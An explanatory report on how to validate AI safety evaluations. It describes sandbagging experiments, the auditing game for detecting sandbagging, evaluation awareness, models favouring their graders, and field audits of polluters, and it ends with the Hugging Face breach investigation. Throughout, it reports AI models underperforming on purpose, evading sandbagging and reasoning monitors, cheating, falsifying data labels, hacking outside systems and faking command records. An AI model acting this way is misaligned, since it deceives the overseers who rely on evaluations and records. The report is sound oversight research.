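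*nostalgebraist's Shortform* criticised a system card that described a developer running the same tests on many snapshots of a model and using the results to guide training. If the developer keeps training until most of the tests pass, the released model will pass most of them whether or not it is aligned.

An example shows how much evidence this can destroy. Suppose a safe model passes a test 95% of the time and a flawed one passes 20% of the time. If the developer tests one model once, a pass is almost five times as likely from a safe model as from a flawed one. Now suppose it tests up to ten snapshots and releases the first that passes. The chance that at least one of ten flawed snapshots passes is

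1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

A safe model would almost certainly produce a pass too, so a pass is now only about 1.1 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. Real snapshots share many flaws, so ten tests don't amount to ten separate chances, and the effect is weaker. Training between snapshots may also have removed the flaw, but the developer can't tell from the repeated test alone and needs a different test that has played no part in training.

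### Telling a real improvement from a fitted one

A held-out test, like Hochberg's independent monitor, must play no part in training or in choosing between versions. The second condition is easy to break. If a team adjusts the training because it dislikes the held-out score, the test has become part of development, and its next result will be less informative. An outside evaluator would prevent this by keeping the questions secret and reporting only the final model's score.

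Fresh questions of the same type can expose memorised answers, but a model trained on look-alike tasks may do well on them too. To detect that, the evaluator needs tasks that call for the same quality in a different form. For the blackmail test, more stories about offices would be a weak check. Tests of whether the model hides its mistakes or exceeds its permissions would give better evidence of alignment in general.

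Even good tests become less useful as developers learn from them. Issues in Science and Technology proposes that evaluation frameworks expire unless someone periodically confirms that they still measure what they are supposed to. Scores on a new test can't be compared directly with those from earlier years, so evaluators would have to run the old and new versions on the same models for a while. A large gap between the two scores would also suggest that the models had been fitted to the old test.

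Behaviour in real use is the most direct check, but it usually comes late. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment as severe as its models showed when they broke into outside systems in 2026. It had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether the environment was real. It has since added such tests, so future training can aim at them too.

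Anthropic then built a simulated copy of the most serious incident. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about assuming that they would behave the same way on the real internet. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test, which is better evidence of a general improvement than the copied scenario alone.

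## Experiments on models that underperform or behave differently when tested

Training aimed at a test usually raises the score, whereas sandbagging lowers the score on a dangerous ability, which can reverse a safety decision. Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if it completes at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks. A model able to complete 70 holds back and completes 40. The developer concludes that the model is not dangerous and releases it without the safeguards its real ability calls for.

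Margins of error don't account for a model that underperforms when tested. If the model scores 40% on 100 tasks, the margin is about 10 points either way, so the developer would conclude that the true rate is probably no higher than 50%. With 1,000 tasks, the margin shrinks to 3 points, which makes the developer more confident in an estimate that is still wrong.

How much sandbagging should worry a validator depends on whether models can do it, whether they do it without being asked, and whether testers would notice. Researchers have good evidence that models can sandbag, much less evidence that they do it without being asked, and a mixed record of catching it.

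### Models that sandbag on request

In 2024, Teun van der Weij and colleagues published the first systematic demonstration that models can deliberately underperform on tests. They told GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security while answering general-knowledge questions normally, and both models could largely do so. The researchers also trained models to hide hazardous knowledge unless the prompt contained a password. These password-locked models are useful in experiments because the password restores the ability, which proves that the model had hidden it rather than lost it.

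OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when OpenAI told the model to underperform on evaluations, it could do so in ways that evaded monitors built to catch such sandbagging. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

These findings show what models can do when instructed. They matter most if the developer wants a low score, because the developer could produce one with a hidden instruction or a short training run. A validator can guard against a hidden instruction by reading the full prompts used in the test, but that would not reveal a password-locked model.

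### Underperformance that nobody requested

In December 2024, Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, checked whether models would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without being told to. It gave models a multiplication test after letting them read documentation. In one version, they read that a score above 50% would lead the developers to remove their arithmetic skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99% of the questions correctly when it had a reason to do well and 34% when a high score would mean losing those skills. The scores of Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 also fell, but by less.

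The researchers gave these models a reason to fail but did not tell them to. The experiment shows that some models will act on such a motive, but it does not estimate how often one arises in an ordinary evaluation.

In a more natural case, a model underperformed to hide its cheating rather than its ability. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a system card in which Anthropic describes a Claude Mythos model that had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. The model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The degraded score may still have been higher than the model could have earned honestly.

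Apollo's more recent tests look for several kinds of deliberately bad work. Apollo spent three days testing a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. The UK AI Security Institute separately tested whether Astra would sabotage AI safety research without being told to, and found no cases.

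Apollo did not treat the low rate as substantial evidence that Astra is aligned, partly because the model so often showed that it knew it was being tested. At the highest reasoning setting, it did so in 50.6% of samples across Apollo's tests. If it showed this awareness equally often in the data-labelling task, and behaved perfectly whenever it did, the falsification rate in the remaining runs would be about 0.34%, still roughly a hundredth of Sol's. Expressed awareness therefore can't explain the improvement, but unexpressed awareness might, and Apollo could not rule that out in three days.

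Some people at OpenAI remain suspicious, including Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring. Transformer reports that Williams told others of being "very worried" that Astra sabotages safety-related tasks it dislikes. This is an informed opinion, not a measurement of how Astra behaves.

A drop in a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities may suggest sandbagging, but a single drop proves little. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, did slightly worse than before on some of OpenAI's biology tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentioned sandbagging as a worry, though more on general grounds than because of the scores. Chance or a change in training could explain a small drop just as well. Despite the lower scores, OpenAI still put the model in its "High" category for biological and chemical risk.

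### The auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that tested how well sandbagging can be detected. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, or held back, on certain tests. A blue team of the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had made them. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI.

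The red team chose five tests, covering general reasoning, programming, hacking, graduate-level science, and noughts and crosses. A sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on one of these tests with its password than without it. A harmless model had to score within 5 points of the model it was built from. The red team could also give any model odd but innocent habits, so the blue team could not win just by spotting that someone had altered a model.

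The blue team could compare each model under test with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model it knew to be harmless. It had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then 80 more in a second phase when it could also train them. To win, it had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any harmless model was, and it had to give evidence that a referee could follow.

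| Model | What it really was | Blue team's suspicion, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would get two and a half right on average. After the first phase, the team said it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The percentages it gave probably overstate its confidence, because the rules rewarded extreme numbers, but most of its judgements were still wrong.

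#### Reading the answers

In an earlier practice game with cruder models, the blue team found one of two sandbagging models by reading transcripts and flagged no harmless ones. The final game was harder because the red team had trained its sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model. Cedar's wrong answers looked like genuine mistakes, and the blue team found nothing suspicious in them.

Harmless models, meanwhile, drew suspicion. An AI agent that reviewed Baobab's science answers thought the model's score of 49.9% was suspicious because it was so close to 50%. Yew was a copy of the model the blue team was using as its trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing. Those layers made Yew look larger, so the team expected more from it and read ordinary failures, such as repeating a command that had already failed, as signs of deliberate underperformance.

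#### Changing the prompt

The blue team reached most of its first-phase verdicts by trying different prompts. The right prompt might get a model that is holding back to show its full ability, so a large improvement should be a warning sign. The team tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses, which it did not expect to help an honest model.

Harmless models often improved as much as sandbagging ones, sometimes after text unrelated to the task. Different models also responded to different prompts, so the reference model was a poor guide to what was normal. The method contributed to the team's one correct accusation, when Oak's hacking score rose by 8 points, but the team used the same reasoning to accuse the harmless models.

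#### Probing internal activity

The blue team also built deception probes by asking each model to play both an honest and a dishonest character and recording the difference in its internal activity. The probes correctly gave clearly raised readings for Cedar on many tests, which was better evidence than anything in the transcripts. The red team was not allowed to train its models against such probes, so the probes had the independence that Hochberg's divergence test requires of a second monitor.

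The blue team did not trust the probe readings enough to act on them. The team saw that double negatives set off the probes in Baobab and Oak but could not correct for this. Maple's readings looked high only when compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, and the effect disappeared with a larger, more varied set. The team also checked whether readings from the probe on Oak's last layer rose when Oak was told to sandbag. They did not, which showed that the probe did not work, so the team ignored it. A validator would need to run the same kind of check before treating a probe's readings as evidence for or against sandbagging.

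#### Training on one solved example

In the second phase, the blue team took one correct solution that a stronger Claude model had written for a test question and repeatedly trained a copy of the suspect model on it. One example can't teach a model much science or programming, so a large improvement across the whole test suggests that the model already had the ability.

Cedar improved sharply, with larger gains on the tests where it had been hiding more ability, and the blue team's suspicion rose from 25% to 96%. The team missed Oak because it ran out of time to set up training on the hacking test. It trained Oak on other tasks instead and checked whether Oak's hacking improved. It did not, and the team lowered its suspicion to 49%. When the researchers trained Oak on the hacking test after the game, its score rose by about 35 points. Training on a different task had worked for Cedar, which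 held back almost everywhere, but this method reveals little about a model that sandbags on only one kind of task.

The method also produced false alarms. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the trusted reference model gained 10 points on some of the reasoning tasks, although neither was hiding anything. Most models played noughts and crosses almost perfectly after seeing an example, because the opponent always made the same replies, so a model could win by copying the example's moves.

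After the game, when the researchers knew which models were sandbagging, they tried other methods. Adding random noise to a model's weights can disrupt whatever makes it hold back. The best noisy versions scored on average 9% above the original on tasks where the model was sandbagging and 4% above it on other tasks. That difference was too small and inconsistent to show that a particular model was sandbagging. Training models to stop refusing requests did not reveal any hidden ability.

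#### How far the result carries

Both sandbagging models in the final game were built to sandbag, and both came from the same base model, Llama-3.3-70B. This setup imitates a dishonest developer fairly well, but it is a less certain guide to a model that starts sandbagging on its own. Taylor and colleagues point out that such a model may have to reason about when and how to underperform, which would give testers reasoning to read. They add that it might also resist further training in ways that a password-locked model does not.

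There is now less hope of catching a model's plan to underperform in its written reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can complete far more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning. A monitor that sees only the model's actions has great difficulty telling whether it failed deliberately.

With ten models in two games and a single blue team, nobody can calculate a reliable detection rate. But a simple example shows why a clean audit is weak evidence. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is sandbagging, and uses methods that catch half of all sandbagging models and never accuse a harmless one. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model is sandbagging falls to

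(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5.3%

That is an improvement, but the auditor's suspicion has fallen by less than half, even on the unrealistic assumption that there are no false alarms.

### Making the decision without an accusation

Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than proving it. Training on one solved example brought out the hidden ability of both sandbagging models, even though the blue team could not always tell these models from harmless ones. Bringing out the ability may be enough for a threshold decision, even without proof of sandbagging.

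In the earlier example, a model scored 40% against a danger line of 50%. If the developer trains a copy on one solved hacking task and the copy scores 70%, the developer should treat the model as dangerous, and doesn't need to know whether the first score was deliberate. An honest model that scored 40% might also reach the line after the same training, just as Baobab and the reference model gained 10 points. Treating that model as dangerous is right if outsiders can train it themselves, because they could get the same improvement, but somewhat too cautious if they can't.

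The score after training can overstate what the model was hiding. Training raised Oak's score on the hacking test by about 35 points, but its password raised it by only 13, which suggests that much of the gain came from ordinary learning. The method also needs a correct solution for the model to copy. For open-ended work such as scientific research, testers may have no agreed solution and may not be able to judge whether the trained model is performing as well as it can.

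### How often models recognise a test

To adjust its behaviour to a test, a model must first recognise the test, deliberately or otherwise. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability by asking models to judge how likely each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts was to be a test. The samples came from 61 datasets and included both evaluations and real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing.

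Models also bring up being tested without being asked. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers it thought they were testing it and added, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

How often a model's reasoning mentions that it may be in a test depends heavily on the test. OpenAI reran 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, keeping each earlier conversation and having a model write a new final turn with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of these, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. In Apollo's more artificial scenarios, Astra's rate was 41.1% or 50.6%, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. A developer could therefore publish a low awareness rate measured on realistic tasks and base its safety claims on different tests.

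According to system card highlights that Mowshowitz relays, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning. The two models had similar results on most alignment evaluations. Mowshowitz thinks it is safe to assume that future versions will always know when they are being tested, unless OpenAI changes course. The trend makes this plausible, but more frequent mentions of testing do not prove constant awareness, and a model can also suspect a test when there isn't one.

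### Awareness compared with changed behaviour

A model can recognise that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. OpenAI calls reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task "metagaming", and regards it as harmless in itself. The company now separately counts cases in which the model's reasoning suggests that awareness of oversight led to the behaviour being scored. This count depends on another model's interpretation of that reasoning, and OpenAI acknowledges that the count does not establish cause.

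In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for seriously misaligned actions, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI dropped every task in which either model had mentioned a possible test, Astra received about 57% fewer. Its advantage should have shrunk if Astra had looked better only because it behaved well when it said it was being tested. The check is partial because it can't remove tasks in which a model recognised the test without saying so.

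#### Telling the model that it is being tested

An experiment can give better evidence about what causes a model's behaviour by changing what the model believes while keeping the task the same. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a task that contained a tempting way to cheat. In one version, the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

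| Anthropic model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The sentence barely affected the older model, but it cut Fable 5.2's cheating by four fifths. Fable 5.2 cheated about 60% as often as the older model when the sentence was absent and about an eighth as often when it was present, so a tester who used only the labelled version would greatly overestimate the improvement.

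This is a small experiment, done in a couple of days on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The sentence was also chosen because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier work. Besides revealing a test, it may discourage shortcuts, since a model could reasonably take a reference to measuring behaviour as a hint that they are unwelcome. A better control would give the same hint without mentioning a benchmark.

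Other results from peralice still suggest that Fable 5.2 avoids recognisable traps. On a benchmark built to tempt models into cheating, it cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, and in most environments it almost never cheated. But it did exploit flaws in the grader for an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap.

In one evaluation, OpenAI found that just telling Astra that its reasoning was monitored could lead it to write much less, which occasionally let it escape detection.

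#### Awareness can also make a model look worse

The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out internet use. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes spotted inaccuracies in it.

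If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that its surroundings are simulated, the 12% rate overstates the danger. But the Claude models that broke into real systems in 2026 had also treated their surroundings as simulated, and they were wrong. A validator therefore can't discount bad behaviour just because the model said it was in a test. The Institute was still running follow-up experiments on this when OpenAI published the system card.

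The same uncertainty affects comparisons between generations of models. In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues at Amazon (2026) tested 11 reasoning models with more than 1,000 scenarios designed to bring out deception, the gaming of evaluations and similar behaviour. They detected risky behaviour at rates from 14.45% to 72.72%, with sharp falls between some generations. They suggest that newer models may be recognising the tests and adapting to them. Better safety training would produce the same pattern, and the detection rates alone can't show which explanation is right.

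### Whether reinforcement learning teaches models to side with the grader

A model trained by reinforcement learning might learn to pursue its grader's approval instead of the developer's aims. When both motives lead to the same behaviour, nobody can tell from that behaviour which one the model has. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo and OpenAI, separated the motives by making the model believe that what the grader would approve conflicted with what the developer wanted.

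Researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, each describing a disagreement between the grader and OpenAI's leadership. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The researchers did not put the disagreement in the prompt because a capable model may recognise it as a test. GPT-5.5, for instance, treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

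The researchers tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a reinforcement learning run, before any safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version sided with the grader over the company's leadership in both directions. On a range of coding tests with neutral choices, such as which kind of quotation mark to use, the influence of the grader's preferences also tended to grow during training. The influence of other parties, such as users and developers, relative to one another changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that training had merely made the model more suggestible.

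The 9% and the 87% are both results for the same late version of o3. A model may keep its promises when it expects an alignment test to reward honesty, and break them when it expects a grader to reward only finished work. Højmark and colleagues found a similar effect in a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to exploit flawed graders. Its average shift towards the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

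The study used versions of o3 that OpenAI never released, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. The invented documents also affected the model in unintended ways. Both sets made the early version break promises less often, probably because they drew attention to honesty. Following the grader is also different from sandbagging. A model that aims for a high grade would normally do its best on a test of hacking ability, and would hold back only if it judged that the grader preferred a low score.

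Reading the models' reasoning would have missed some of this. In separate tests designed to reveal such behavior, the two o3 versions reasoned about their graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so in at least 7% of transcripts the model took such actions without mentioning the grader. Comparing two differently trained copies avoids that problem, but an outside validator can make the comparison only if the developer allows the model to be retrained.

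## Field evidence on audits and unannounced inspections

An outside evaluator usually depends on the AI developer for access and scheduling, and sometimes for payment. Factory auditors have long worked under similar arrangements, and researchers have measured what happens when those arrangements change. In these field studies, researchers can check an audit's accuracy against independent evidence, such as a second pollution reading, a record of deaths or a satellite image.

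### Who chooses, pays and rechecks the auditor

Since 1996, many heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to commission a yearly emissions audit for the state regulator. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. Under the state's rules, auditors must renew their certificates every two years, can't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

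Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with 473 of these plants. Under the old system, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the commonest kind in the trial. Some auditors had probably not taken all the readings they reported. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

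- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

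Near the end of the trial, the engineers also rechecked plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. These are approximate shares of readings within the legal limit, for all pollutants together:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| According to the recheck | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit for airborne particles. Rechecks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit, so most of the clustering in the auditors' reports doesn't seem to come from plants cutting pollution only as far as the law required.

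Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of this, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because accurate audits exposed the worst polluters to the harshest penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% when the plant exceeded it tenfold.

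The trial can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant under the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which is the best clue to the effect of a single change, although other things could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another, because a plant could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no rechecks, and an auditor would still want a reputation for leniency without random assignment.

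Even infrequent rechecks can be a threat to an auditor who falsifies many reports. If an auditor falsifies reports at five plants, each with an independent 20% chance of a recheck, the chance of facing at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

### Random and unannounced inspections

California's workplace safety regulator randomly chose some employers in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar employers that the regulator had not inspected. Relative to the comparison group, the inspected employers' injury rates fell by 9.4% and the cost of their injuries fell by 26%. Both estimates have wide margins of error, 2–18% for the rate and 8–51% for the cost.

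The comparison is weaker than the word "randomized" suggests. The researchers had to find matches for the inspected employers because they did not know which employers had been in the original draw, according to the Department of Labor's review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, which rates the evidence as moderate. The injury figures also come from compensation claims, which employers could discourage after an inspection. The fall in injury costs is some evidence against this, because expensive injuries are harder to hide.

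Random selection also removes one reason to underreport. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a federal programme, Site-Specific Targeting, that aimed inspections at workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. An employer can lower its chance of such an inspection by recording fewer injuries, which has no effect when workplaces are chosen at random.

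However, random visits find fewer serious violations than visits the regulator chooses. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a parallel trial in Gujarat that doubled the rate of government inspections at some plants, with the extra visits chosen at random. Compliance rose only slightly. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year and might inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Simulations in the paper suggest that visits chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. An AI regulator with few inspectors would therefore want to send most of them where it suspects violations. But its suspicions would rest partly on what developers chose to report, so it should keep some visits random.

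#### Hospitals during inspection weeks

Surprise has limits even when nobody leaks the date. Inspectors from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, arrive without warning every 18 to 36 months and stay for several days. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys*, studied Medicare patients at 1,984 hospitals and compared inspection weeks with the three weeks before and after:

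| | Died within 30 days, inspection weeks | Other weeks | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals | 7.03% | 7.21% | 0.12 points |
| Major teaching hospitals | 5.93% | 6.41% | 0.38 points |

The difference for all hospitals is small, about one death in every 830 patients, with a margin of error from 0.01 to 0.22 percentage points. But when the researchers shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, 99.5% of the shuffles produced a smaller drop.

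Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that infection rates and most of the other measures that inspectors examine did not improve, and that the effect faded soon after the inspectors left. The researchers suspect that staff were more vigilant. This wasn't gaming, since patients benefited, but an inspector who took the inspection week as typical would have judged the hospital slightly too favourably. The lack of warning stopped hospitals from preparing, but staff could still change their behaviour once the inspectors arrived.

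### Tests with a published timetable

The US Environmental Protection Agency lets many air monitors run only one day in six, because daily monitoring costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for the one-in-six schedule. It publishes the monitoring dates in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to examine air quality on the other five days.

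Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent readings had approached the legal limit, and almost vanished when its air had been clean. There was no gap around monitors that ran every day, and the gap around the others disappeared when a monitor was retired. The satellite data are imprecise because the satellite passes only once a day and measures the whole column of air, but ordinary errors would not follow a six-day cycle.

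Local governments seem to have helped lower pollution on monitored days. Whole counties pass or fail the air standard, not individual factories. On monitored days, cities were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking people to pollute less. The average gap of 1.6% hardly matters for most purposes, but the readings were most misleading when a county was close to failing, which is when the regulator most needed accurate ones.

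A monitored party can also avoid a bad reading by not taking one. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested whether air-quality monitors tended to shut down on days when local governments had forecast bad air. Among more than 1,300 monitors, it found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. An AI developer could similarly postpone an evaluation that it expects a model to fail, so a validator should ask about missing results as well as bad ones.

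#### Volkswagen on the road

Volkswagen's test-detecting software relied partly on the car's speed, the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the official laboratory test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on.

In 2014 Gregory Thompson and colleagues at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so driving conditions alone could not explain the Volkswagens' results.

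A stricter laboratory limit would not have exposed the problem. Volkswagen could have met it by increasing emissions control during the test, which would have improved its published scores while its cars polluted as much as before on the road. The road test exposed the problem because it lacked the cues the software used to detect laboratory tests. It didn't need to be secret or use a tougher standard.

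### Automatic recording and what it leaves open

China automated its air monitoring city by city, and *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares readings from just before and just after each switch. Reported levels of PM10, particles up to ten micrometres wide, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. The air can't have become that much dirtier in so many places exactly when the equipment changed, so the earlier figures must have been too low. According to the American Economic Association, the estimated change was positive in more than 70% of the cities and statistically significant in 33 of them. Underreporting was worse in poorer and more polluted cities.

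People also searched online more for face masks and air filters after the switch. The false readings had probably kept some of them from buying protection.

Automation changed how officials cheated. Some sprayed water near the sensors, and officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms that it selected and paid. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* that cities then began giving other work to the firm that ran their monitors. The probability of such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from 12.5%. After the contracts, the firm's monitors showed a fall in pollution that satellites did not, and officials took less action against polluters near the stations. The researchers estimate that this undid 65% to 130% of the reform's improvement in the cities involved.

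Paying auditors independently is therefore not enough if they can earn other income from the party they audit. An AI regulator that hired its own evaluators would also have to ask what consulting or other business they had with the developer.

### Surprise for a developer and surprise for a model

An AI evaluation can surprise a developer in at least three ways:

| What the developer doesn't know | How an evaluator could arrange this | What it prevents |
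|---|---|---|
| The date | Test a released model through ordinary customer accounts on random days | Stricter filters that operate only during the test |
| The scope | Choose the questions after the developer has finished the model | Training aimed at those questions |
| The model version | Pick at random from a complete list of models in use | Submitting a safer version than the one in use |

An evaluator can easily keep a test date secret if anyone can buy the product and the developer can't identify the evaluator's accounts. Secrecy is much harder for a model that only the developer's staff use, because they have to give the evaluator access. Randomly choosing which version to test requires a truthful list of versions and a way to confirm that the tested model is the one chosen, such as a digital fingerprint of its weights.

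A model may detect an unannounced test if the content of the prompt looks like a test, just as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests without relying on the date. An evaluator can remove familiar cues, as the road test did, but nobody has a complete list of the cues that a model might use.

The closest equivalent to a daily air monitor is an outside reviewer who samples transcripts of real use, as suggested earlier for near misses. Nothing in a task shows whether the reviewer will read it, so the model can't behave better only on the sampled tasks. It may still behave better overall because any transcript could be reviewed.

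A random sample has to be large to catch rare violations. Suppose a model seriously exceeds its permissions in 1 of every 100,000 tasks. A random sample of 10,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of containing a violation, and a reviewer would need about 300,000 tasks for a 95% chance. If an automatic filter can pick out a group of tasks in which 1 in 1,000 is a violation, reviewing about 3,000 of those gives the same 95% chance. The Gujarat regulator had the same advantage when it chose which plants to visit. But the filter may miss violations that the model has concealed well, so some of the sample should remain random.

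Records can also be false. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents learned to make the record show one command while they ran another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found faked commands in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those examined. All the detected cases were small, obvious experiments, but subtler ones would have been harder to find. A developer that wants to rely on such records has to keep them where its agents can't alter them. Customers may also reasonably object to outsiders reading their conversations.

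### The Hugging Face investigation as an audit

Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. Their investigation of the breach gives an unusually clear picture of an AI audit, because they published its terms:

| | Gujarat trial | Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Random assignment | Agreement between OpenAI and the investigators' organisations |
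| Payment | Flat fee from a central fund | No fee, but OpenAI provided free use of its models, worth about $400,000 |
| Scope | Standard list of pollutants | 18 days of events and seven agreed questions |
| Check on the evidence | Independent engineers repeated 20% of readings | Investigators traced 100 random messages back to the agents that sent them |
| Control over the report | Auditor sent it to the plant and the regulator | OpenAI could redact non-public information |

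OpenAI allowed the investigators to examine the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, and the investigators spent six days on its premises. Those 18 days covered about a quarter of the 70 days between the agents' first use of the message board and OpenAI's discovery of their role in the attack. Nearly all the data came from July 7 or later.

The seven questions concerned the models involved, their instructions, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they cooperated, and whether the hacking test had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last of these. The investigators agreed not to examine:

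- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the security breach had gone
- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs
- whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern of incidents
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how the behaviour had arisen in training

The investigation could therefore explain much of what the agents did, but it could not determine whether OpenAI should have stopped its tests when a team noticed the message board in May. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had barely discussed "OpenAI's organizational failures". These omissions are serious for anyone validating a risk assessment, because a developer's claim that risk is low depends partly on its safeguards and on how its staff respond to warnings.

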